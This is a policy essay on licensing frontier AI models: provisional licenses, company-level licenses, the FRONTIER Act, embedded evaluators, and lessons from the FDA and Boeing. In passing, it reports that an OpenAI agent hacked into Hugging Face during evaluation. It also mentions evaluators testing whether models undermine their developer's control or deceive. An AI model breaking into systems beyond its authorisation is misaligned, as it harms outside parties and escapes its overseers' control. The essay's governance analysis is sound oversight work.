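| Expiry | Permission ends on day 90 unless the regulator has granted a full license |

A faster full review differs from a provisional license because the regulator decides sooner on the same evidence, and the developer has no further obligations afterwards. A developer's own limited preview may look like a provisional license to users, but the developer can end it at any time. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 had features of both, since the government approved the customers. Even so, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the company promised only "broader availability in the coming weeks". No published terms required it to produce particular evidence by a particular date.

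No one appears to have published a full proposal for provisional licensing of frontier models, at least under that name, but several writers have proposed parts of one. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, in which a named authority gives permission "for a bounded period, with conditions". One possible decision is to restrict the system's scope, duration and users while evidence is incomplete. The method is meant for organizations that deploy AI, and Srivastava does not claim that it leads to better decisions.

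*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that make a system's right to operate "conditional" and "revocable". The issuer could suspend a certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence behind the certificate proved wrong or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators revised their thresholds. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), regulators would run the tiers that determine who gets what level of access, which developers now decide.

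The closest thing in law to a provisional license is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a new product. A European proposal would require authorities to agree with each participant on a plan covering objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The proposed sandboxes would admit only systems not yet on the market, whereas a provisional license would allow sales.

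### The argument for early, limited release

The case for provisional licenses rests on four claims:

1. Some risks show only when people use a model.
2. Limits on use keep the harm small in the meantime.
3. The missing evidence will arrive before the license expires.
4. The government can withdraw permission if the evidence is bad.

If all four are true, a limited release is better than a long wait, and also better than a full release on thin evidence.

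*Certified Safe* points out that widespread use can reveal problems that rigorous testing missed, especially when someone invents new software that makes an existing model more effective. It proposes continued testing and inspection after full approval, with the power to suspend or revoke that approval. The need for evidence from use is therefore a reason to monitor every licensed model, but it justifies lowering the initial licensing standard only if the regulator could not get good enough evidence any other way. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the stricter alternative, in which an unsatisfied regulator demands more tests, safeguards or training before release.

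Limits on use work well against ordinary mistakes. Srivastava breaks down the expected loss from a technical failure into three factors:

expected loss per use = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm.

Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds makes a mistake on 1% of requests, the company's controls miss 10% of the mistakes, and each missed mistake costs $200. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $200, or 20 cents per request. A license for 10,000 requests a day would limit the expected loss to $2,000 a day. The company can also limit the loss from each mistake by having its server reject any refund above a set amount, whatever the model writes.

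The same calculation is much less reassuring for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one attacker among the permitted users may be enough. Harm can also occur before a model has any users. OpenAI's agent hacked into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating it and had deliberately left safeguards off, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

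Limits on what a model may do are often more useful than a cap on users. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a model that drafts messages for a clinician to check. Evidence that this is safe does not show that the model can safely advise patients on its own. If the evidence for a use is insufficient, an institution should gather more, narrow the use or not rely on the model. A provisional license could narrow the use while more evidence is gathered, but this works only if the limits prevent the dangerous use. A ban on autonomous action, for example, does little to stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen.

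### Whether the evidence will arrive in time

A tight cap on users also limits what the regulator can learn. With 10,000 users for 75 days, the developer would have 750,000 user-days of data by the time its report was due. With no serious incidents in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one per 250,000 user-days, at 95% confidence. After general release to 100 million users, that rate would mean 400 serious incidents a day. The bound also assumes that later users resemble the first 10,000, which is unlikely if the first group had to identify themselves and the later group includes criminals.

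The regulator could raise the cap in stages. If a million people then used the model for 30 days without a serious incident, the highest rate consistent with that record would fall to about one per 10 million user-days, or ten incidents a day after general release. This approach would be reasonable for errors that do limited damage. For catastrophic risks, collecting enough data would expose too many people, so the evidence would have to come from deliberate testing, most of which could take place before release.

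A regulator also needs staff to read the reports, so granting provisional licenses because it is short of staff would only postpone the work. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and describes it as too small even for systematic assessments of models. The FDA has had similar trouble with medical devices that use AI. It can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale, but has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand this surveillance much, according to the Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025).

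### When the successor arrives first

Suppose a developer finishes a new flagship model every 60 days and gets the 90-day license described above. It releases model A on day 0 and finishes model B on day 60. The evidence on A is due on day 75, when most customers may already have moved to B.

If model B gets its own 90-day license, its evidence is due on day 135, but model C is ready on day 120. Every model has a successor 15 days before its evidence is due, so the developer could let each license lapse and keep selling frontier models indefinitely without earning a full license.

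One fix is for the successor to inherit the unmet conditions. The developer could release B on day 60, but A's deadlines would still apply, and the two models together could have no more than 10,000 users. The deadlines must not restart with each new model, or the evidence would never fall due. On day 75 the developer would report on 75 days of A and 15 days of B. Even if every user had switched to B at once, there would be only a fifth as much evidence on B alone as there would have been on A after 75 days.

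How much of A's record counts towards B depends on what changed. Srivastava proposes listing the parts of a system that each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects. Evidence that identity checks work would still count for B if the checks stayed the same, but evidence that users had failed to get help with cyberattacks would not, because B might be better at cyberattacks. The developer should have to prove that old evidence still applies, since it knows best what it changed. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a similar rule for software tools in aviation, where the applicant must show whether a change requires requalification.

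The other fix is to keep B off the market until A has its full license. The table shows the case where the regulator grants each full license on day 90 of the provisional one. The developer can then release every model in order or skip some to stay current.

| Model | Finished | Released, if in order | Released, if the developer skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| B | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
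| C | Day 120 | Day 180 | Never |
| D | Day 180 | Day 270 | Day 180 |
| E | Day 240 | Day 360 | Day 270 |

If a developer released every model in order, each would wait 30 days longer than the one before. A sensible developer would instead drop every third model, and the others would come out no more than 30 days late. The rule would thus lengthen the release interval to 90 days, which is 20% to 30% longer than the current medians for OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships. It would also give the developer a strong reason to collect its evidence early, because B would not be delayed if A received its full license on day 60.

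But the rule would also block a successor that fixes A's faults. Inheritance is therefore better when B scores about the same as A on dangerous-capability tests, and blocking is better when B is markedly more capable. The advocacy group ControlAI makes a similar distinction in its licensing plan, which would automatically approve applications that do not significantly upgrade a licensed model's capabilities. Most new flagship models would face the stricter treatment.

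### Whether a release can be reversed

Withdrawing permission requires legal power and a practical way to stop people from using the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's deployment if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Developers might challenge a suspension in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks of restricting AI, warns that approval regulation may raise questions of procedural due process, which in American law can include a right to a hearing before the government takes something away. A developer probably has a weaker claim if its license expires on a date it accepted at the start than if the government revokes the license early.

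A model is easiest to withdraw when it runs only on servers the developer controls. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within hours and later restored it. But shutting a model off does not undo what people have already done with it. An attacker keeps any working exploit the model wrote, and a competitor may have used its answers to train another model.

Nobody can recall published model weights, since anyone can download or modify them, as Lawfare notes. Even physical products, which can be destroyed and can't be copied for free, can be hard to recover in time. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. By the time they had found the remaining 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died, according to *Certified Safe*.

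Published weights would therefore remain available after a provisional license for them expired. The regulator could instead issue a provisional license for access through the developer's servers and require a full license before the developer published the weights. An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested a similar sequence of research papers, then hosted access, and finally the weights. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* likewise places an "exclusivity period" before a model enters the public domain. Waiting would hurt researchers who need the weights and companies that cannot send their data to someone else's servers. Still, a regulator that isn't sure a model is safe shouldn't begin by allowing publication of the weights, because it can't reverse that release.

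Theft could turn a hosted model into an open one. Anderljung and colleagues warned that thieves could take a model even before deployment, so limiting users does not remove this risk. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level at which a company can "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Security may well have improved since then, but a company should have to prove its security before it receives a provisional license. Withdrawing the license after a theft would cut off legitimate users but not the thieves or anyone they shared the model with. The regulator might even want to keep the model available to people defending computer systems.

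Customers' reliance on a model can also make withdrawal difficult. The Cato Institute points out that uncertainty over what the government may do to a model can disrupt businesses around the world that rely on it. If a hospital's appointment system runs on a model, for example, shutting the model off could delay treatment. The longer a provisional license lasts and the more customers it allows, the harder it is for officials to let it expire.

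The license could require the developer to tell customers the expiry date and keep the last fully licensed model running as a fallback. Running the fallback would use computing power that developers would rather use for new models, and they now retire some models within months. But without a fallback, the regulator would have to choose between leaving a doubtful model on sale and cutting off customers who had done nothing wrong.

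### When provisional permission becomes permanent

Critics of provisional licenses can point to drug regulation, where some companies have kept selling a drug after missing the deadline for the trials meant to confirm that it works. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to delay, because it would already be earning money from the model, and further testing might only give the regulator a reason to withdraw it. Officials would also find it easier to extend a license than to take a popular product off the market.

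Existing AI rules offer little protection against this. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes the default in AI governance as "implicit permanent validity". The EU AI Act is a partial exception. Under Article 44, certificates that outside assessors issue for high-risk systems last at most four or five years, depending on the system. But that is far longer than most frontier models stay on sale, and companies that assess their own systems get no such certificate to expire.

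Supporters can reply that automatic expiry shifts the burden of proof from officials, who would otherwise have to justify revoking a license, to the developer, who must justify keeping it. However, expiry on day 90 is little threat to a company that plans to replace the model on day 60. The deadline matters only if the unmet conditions pass to the successor or block its release.

From the first day, sales limits put pressure on the developer to qualify for a full license. Suppose a model would earn $1 million a day under the limits and $5 million a day with a full license. If the developer got the full license on day 45 instead of day 90, it would gain 45 × $4 million, or $180 million. If the provisional license allowed unlimited sales, the developer would gain nothing by qualifying early.

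If the developer delivers its evidence on time and the regulator is late, the fairest rule would let the license continue until the regulator decides, with the same limits on users and sales. The developer would still lose money every day of the delay, so it would have good reason to press for an answer.

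## Licensing the developer instead of each model

A developer license covers the company, so the regulator doesn't have to start again with each new model, as it does with provisional licenses. Before granting one, the regulator examines how the company tests its models, protects their weights, decides what to release and handles incidents. If the regulator is satisfied, the company may release models for as long as the license lasts, without applying for each one.

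Licensing the developer removes Premise 1 of the mismatch argument, that every new model would need its own decision. Suppose the examination takes 180 days and the license lasts two years. A developer that finishes a flagship every 60 days could release about twelve under one license without delay, as long as it applied for renewal six months before the license ran out. If each model needed its own 180-day examination, the public would be three generations behind. Under developer licensing, only a newcomer would have to wait, until it received its first license.

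A regulator that licenses the developer gives up reviewing each model before release. The license is then a real check only to the extent that examining a company predicts the safety of models it has not yet built.

### The case for regulating the company

Entity-based regulation applies to a company based on its own characteristics, such as its size, whereas model-based regulation applies based on the characteristics of a model, usually the amount of computing used to train it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for the entity-based approach. Under the paper's example of a trigger, regulation would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

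One argument for licensing developers is that compute thresholds are a weak way to decide which models to regulate. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from thinking longer before it answered, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that a California bill had just proposed as its threshold. The list of companies that spend billions on AI changes much more slowly than their training methods do, and legislators can follow it without much technical knowledge.

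Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a review, but the two together could be dangerous. They add that if a dangerous property triggered the rules, developers would have a reason not to look for it.

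Supporters of licensing developers compare AI with drugs and banking. Approving the drug itself makes sense because the manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a drug riskier once it has left the factory. Governments supervise the bank, however, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A model on a developer's servers is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on filters and monitoring that the developer has to keep running.

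*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, similarly argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A license for each release would have come too late, but a license for the company could cover how it runs its experiments.

These are good reasons to supervise companies, but they do not establish how strict the supervision should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on that, and their trigger could lead to only an annual report. They also accept that some rules about models may still be needed.

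### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American attempt to regulate developers by size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, saying that not every developer "should be regulated the same way". The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets three tiers of developers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

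| Tier | Which companies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on new models and on serious incidents |
| Large | Those that also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past three years | A published safety framework, registration and a yearly outside audit |
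| Very large | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the same period | Continuous assessment by an independent verification organization |

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on research but had no revenue would therefore avoid the audit, no matter how capable its model was.

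The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The bill sets a loose standard for this, requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could meet that standard while being quite dangerous.

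An IVO would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. Commerce would have to revoke the IVO's license if its methods became obsolete. It would also have to revoke the license if a model the IVO had verified proved inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

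The bill thus licenses the evaluators but only requires developers to register. A large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current registration, but it can register by filing a form and paying a fee, without passing a safety test. The fine for operating without a registration is $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company of that size.

The commerce secretary could still stop a release by suspending a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension power would cover the model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. This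 power is stronger than the one in Anthropic's draft bill, under which Commerce would first need a judge's agreement. But the developer could release any model that didn't present an imminent catastrophic risk, even if an IVO objected.

The assessments would also start late. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules, companies would have a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one got its license, and the first report could take another six months. That adds up to two years, not counting the time to license the first IVO.

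Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models but, Hashim and colleagues report, would not override stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress.

### Regulatory markets and industry bodies

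IVOs resemble an older idea, regulatory markets, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government sets targets, such as a maximum rate of a certain harm, and licenses private regulators to meet them. Each developer must choose a licensed regulator and obey its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, which a government agency might be slow to develop.

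A private regulator in this system could stop a release if its rules required approval, whereas an IVO under the FRONTIER Act could only report. To deter developers from simply choosing the most lenient regulator, Hadfield and Clark would have the government measure results and withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients did badly. This could work for fraud or software failures, which happen often enough to measure. It would work poorly for catastrophes, because lax and strict regulators could both go ten years without a catastrophe among their clients.

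Another possibility is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry. In Lawfare's version, every frontier developer would have to follow the body's rules, and could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The body's power to stop a release would depend on the rules it wrote. Because there would be only one such body, developers could not choose a more lenient regulator, but they might come to control this one. Lawfare argues that careful design of the body's governance and its relationship with the supervisor can limit that risk.

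### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have begun to let outsiders examine them without a law requiring it. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed each company over a fixed period rather than around a product launch.

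Anthropic went further in the fall by giving METR "employee-like access" to the company, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

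The first major report based on this access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. A review of a single model would probably not have revealed this. But the report also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

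A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. The company refused, saying the details could help other developers, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence. He set a deadline of December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). A licensing authority would need a legal right to see such evidence, since it could hardly renew a license based on a report with the main evidence missing.

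OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo has six people at the company for four months, examining whether models try to undermine their developer's control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and does not let it publish results about models used only internally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

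In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. The evaluators at both companies can publish a warning but cannot stop a release, and the company can ignore the warning or end the arrangement. Apollo Research (2026) concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight.

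The White House accord of September 2026 makes outside scrutiny more widespread but no stronger. Its six signatories have until December 31 to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the requirements. The accord gives the auditors no known power over releases.

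| Scheme | What outsiders examine | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The company, at least every six months for the largest | The commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Regulatory market | Whatever the private regulator's rules require | The private regulator, if its rules say so |
| Self-regulatory organization | Whatever the industry body's rules require | The industry body, if its rules say so |
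| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreed parts of the company's work | Only the company |
| White House accord | Safety practices, to standards still to come | Only the company |

None of these is yet a developer license, because a company can start work without convincing anyone that its practices are adequate. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues this is the central gap. It points out that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent it. Two older programs in other industries came closer to approving the company itself.

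### The FDA's attempt to approve software companies

In 2017 the FDA began testing whether it could approve the makers of medical software instead of each product. It had much the same problem as a regulator of AI models, because companies updated health apps every few weeks while the rules for medical devices assumed that products changed slowly.

Under the Software Precertification Pilot Program, the FDA would first assess a company's record in five areas: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A company that passed could sell its lower-risk software without further review and its higher-risk software after a shorter review. In return, it would give the FDA data on how its products performed in use. More than 100 companies applied, and the FDA chose nine, including Apple, Samsung, Roche, Johnson & Johnson and smaller firms such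 as Pear Therapeutics, which made apps to treat addiction and insomnia.

The program soon conflicted with the law, which required the FDA to judge devices rather than companies. In October 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith asked the agency what authority it had to judge companies instead. During its tests, the FDA kept the ordinary standard and ran the new process alongside it. Pear's insomnia app, Somryst, went through both before the FDA cleared it in March 2020. This was a cautious way to compare the two processes, but companies in the pilot did extra work and gained little time.

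The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its final report concluded that fast-changing software might benefit from a new kind of regulation, but that the agency could not adopt the pilot's approach without new legislation. The FDA had also been able to try it on only a few products. Three months later, Congress gave the agency clear authority for predetermined change control plans, under which it still approves products rather than developers.

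The pilot is weaker evidence against company-level approval than people sometimes claim, because the FDA never found out whether companies with high marks went on to make safer software. It would have had to appraise many companies, including mediocre ones, let them sell products under the new rules, and compare their marks with later recalls. The pilot had only nine volunteers, most of them large and well regarded, which was too few and too similar a group to test this even if the law had allowed the experiment.

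The pilot shows that a developer license needs its own statute. Pear, one of the participants, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and sold its products to other companies. If the FDA had allowed an app onto the market because of Pear's good practices, it would have had to decide what to do with the app once those practices, and most of the people behind them, were gone. A law for AI developers would have to specify what happens to a model when its developer fails, merges or loses its safety staff.

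### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on private engineers for some of its certification work. Since 2009 it has authorized a unit of Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether the company's designs meet federal rules. The unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised it. The FAA still decided whether to certify each type of aircraft, so the arrangement was not a developer license, but its decisions depended heavily on Boeing's findings about its own designs.

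The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, to judge for itself whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in the project, and key FAA officials did not know.

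The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, was harsher. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

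One of the committee's findings bears on the definition of a material change. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. Boeing was in effect deciding what counted as new, and it had a large financial interest in the decision.

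Not everyone blamed delegation. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound, and that treating the MAX as a new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. Commercial flying became very safe while the FAA was delegating much of this work, and the agency probably could not have hired enough engineers to do it all itself.

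In December 2020, Congress narrowed delegation, leaving routine work with the company and moving the riskiest judgments back to the FAA. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a company's unit, and it is illegal for managers to put undue pressure on them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate decisions about new or critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, such as how fast a pilot will react.

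### Objections to a developer license

The Boeing case supports the most serious objection, that a company with an approved process can still produce a dangerous product. The problem is worse with AI, because a developer can carry out every step it promised and still miss an ability that nobody thought to test for.

Frequent releases also turn a small failure rate into a large risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each release a model about every 32 days on average. Five developers at that pace would make 57 releases a year. If their processes let through a seriously dangerous model 1% of the time, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one such release in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%.

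Supporters can reply that reviews of individual models also miss things, and that a good company will find more in months of work than an official will in 30 days. The license could also require a fixed set of tests before every release. These points support having both kinds of check, but they don't show that examining the company can replace examining the model.

Companies also usually pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor that wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and would not let payment for the yearly audit depend on the result, but the developer would still choose the auditor. Auditors can also have non-financial ties to developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's socially to meet the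 independence standards that apply to accountants, and that METR has no authority Anthropic cannot take away.

A licensing authority could address part of this problem by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the evaluators itself. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a similar arrangement in a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the auditor's readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut their pollution. Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations, since only a few organizations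 are qualified and their staff often know people at all the leading companies.

A license for a whole company might also be too disruptive to revoke. If the regulator withdrew one model's license, customers could move to the developer's previous model, but withdrawing the developer's license might cut off hospitals, banks and government departments from every model they used from that company on the same day. The company would know that officials were very reluctant to do this.

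The FAA never withdrew Boeing's authorization, even after the crashes, but it imposed smaller penalties. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it returned part of that work only in 2025. In 2022 it renewed the authorization for three years, although Boeing had asked for five. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build each month.

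An AI regulator could likewise leave existing models on sale and suspend only the right to release new ones without review. A 180-day suspension would hurt a developer, which would have to submit two or three flagship models for individual approval while its competitors released theirs without review. Officials might be willing to use this penalty because it would do little harm to customers.

Large companies may gain from licensing because they can spread the cost over more business. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company that spent $10 billion a year would pay 0.2% of its budget, while one that spent $1 billion would pay 2%. A newcomer would also have to wait for its first license while established companies kept releasing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a high spending threshold leaves out small companies. They are right, and this is an advantage over rules that cover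 every model. But the threshold also exempts a dangerous model if it is cheap to build. A company could copy much of a leading model's ability at a fraction of the original cost by training on its answers. A spending threshold therefore needs a second trigger based on what a model can do.

### A developer license with review above a threshold

A combined design would use the developer license for ordinary releases and require individual review only for models that cross a capability threshold. European rules for car software are similar. A manufacturer has its update process certified, then returns to the authority when an update affects the car's approval. The table shows how the combined design could work for AI, using illustrative numbers.

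| Situation | What the developer must do | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores less than 10 points above the last reviewed one on every dangerous-capability test | Send the regulator the results | The developer |
| The model scores 10 points or more above it on any test | Submit the model for a 30-day review | The regulator |
| The developer wants to publish the weights | Submit the model for a full review, whatever its scores | The regulator |
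| The developer has concealed an incident or broken its safety rules | Submit every new model until it has fixed the problem | The regulator |
| An unlicensed company's model reaches a fixed danger level | Apply for a license and a review of the model | The regulator |

The workload would be manageable without a large agency. Suppose five developers each finish a flagship model every 70 days, and every second one crosses the threshold. The regulator would receive about 13 models a year, compared with 57 if it reviewed every model, and 30-day reviews would keep just over one team busy on average. Examining each company for 180 days every two years would occupy another one and a quarter teams. The regulator would also need some spare capacity for busy periods.

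The weak point is the measurement that triggers the review. If the developer runs the tests, it has the same temptation as Boeing in 2013 to present something new as a modest extension of something old. It could test the model with poor instructions, or stop testing when the score neared the limit. Evaluators inside the company could help by watching the tests and repeating them. The regulator could also repeat the tests on a random fifth of the releases that developers had classed as ordinary. A company that wrongly classed three releases would then have a 49% chance of being caught at least once, rising to 89% for ten releases. At those odds, the threat of losing the right to release without review would be a strong deterrent.

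The threshold should apply as soon as a model reaches it in testing, even if the developer does not yet plan to sell it, because incidents like the Hugging Face hack can happen before release. From that point, the developer's license could require stronger security and closer monitoring. The regulator could begin its review at the same time, which would shorten the wait before release.

This design brings back part of the delay that a pure developer license removes. If half of all flagships need a 30-day review, the average flagship comes out up to 15 days late, and the delayed ones are the most capable. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones. If it caught every flagship, the regulator would have 26 reviews a year and the public would wait a month for each model, which is less than half the usual gap between one developer's flagships.

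## Is delay a cost or the purpose of a license?

If every new flagship model needed a 30-day review, the public would wait a month for each one. In most arguments about licensing, this delay is considered a drawback. But many supporters of licensing, now including the heads of several AI companies, think AI is developing too fast and would welcome at least part of the delay.

Suppose a developer waits 60 days for a license. For the first 20 days, its model sits in a queue because every review team is busy. Testers then examine the model for 30 days and find nothing wrong, but the law requires another ten days so that banks and hospitals can repair software flaws the model might help attackers find. The time in the queue is waste, while the testing takes time but produces information. The last ten days are a brake, a delay people want because it gives defenses, institutions and safety research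 time to catch up. Hospitals can also repair their software while the model is in the queue, so someone who wants a brake won't see those 20 days as a complete waste.

### When a delay is worth it

A review that lasts R days is worth the delay when

p × q(R) × L + a(R) > b × R.

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw its developer missed, q(R) is the chance that the review finds it, and L is the loss it would cause. The daily benefit of release, b, counts only the improvement over the previous model, because customers can keep using that one. The value of time to adapt is a(R). The formula assumes that finding a flaw prevents the whole loss, which favors the case for review.

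The table shows the net gain or loss from reviews of different lengths, using invented numbers. In the first case, there is a 2% chance of a flaw that would cost $50 billion, release is worth $20 million a day, and time to adapt is worth $5 million a day. The second case has the same risk, but release is worth $50 million a day and time to adapt has no value. The third is the same as the first, except that time to adapt is worth $25 million a day. In the fourth, there is a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, release is worth $20 million a day, and time to adapt has no value.

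| Review time | Chance of finding a flaw | 1. Moderate values | 2. Release worth more | 3. Adapting worth more | 4. Possible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 35% | +$140 million | −$350 million | +$420 million | +$3.2 billion |
| 30 days | 50% | +$50 million | −$1 billion | +$650 million | +$4.4 billion |
| 90 days | 70% | −$650 million | −$3.8 billion | +$1.15 billion | +$5.2 billion |
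| 180 days | 80% | −$1.9 billion | −$8.2 billion | +$1.7 billion | +$4.4 billion |

In the first case, a 30-day review avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $500 million. Time to adapt adds $150 million in benefits, and the delay costs $600 million. The review is better than none, but a 14-day review is better still, because the extra 16 days cost $320 million and add only $230 million in benefits.

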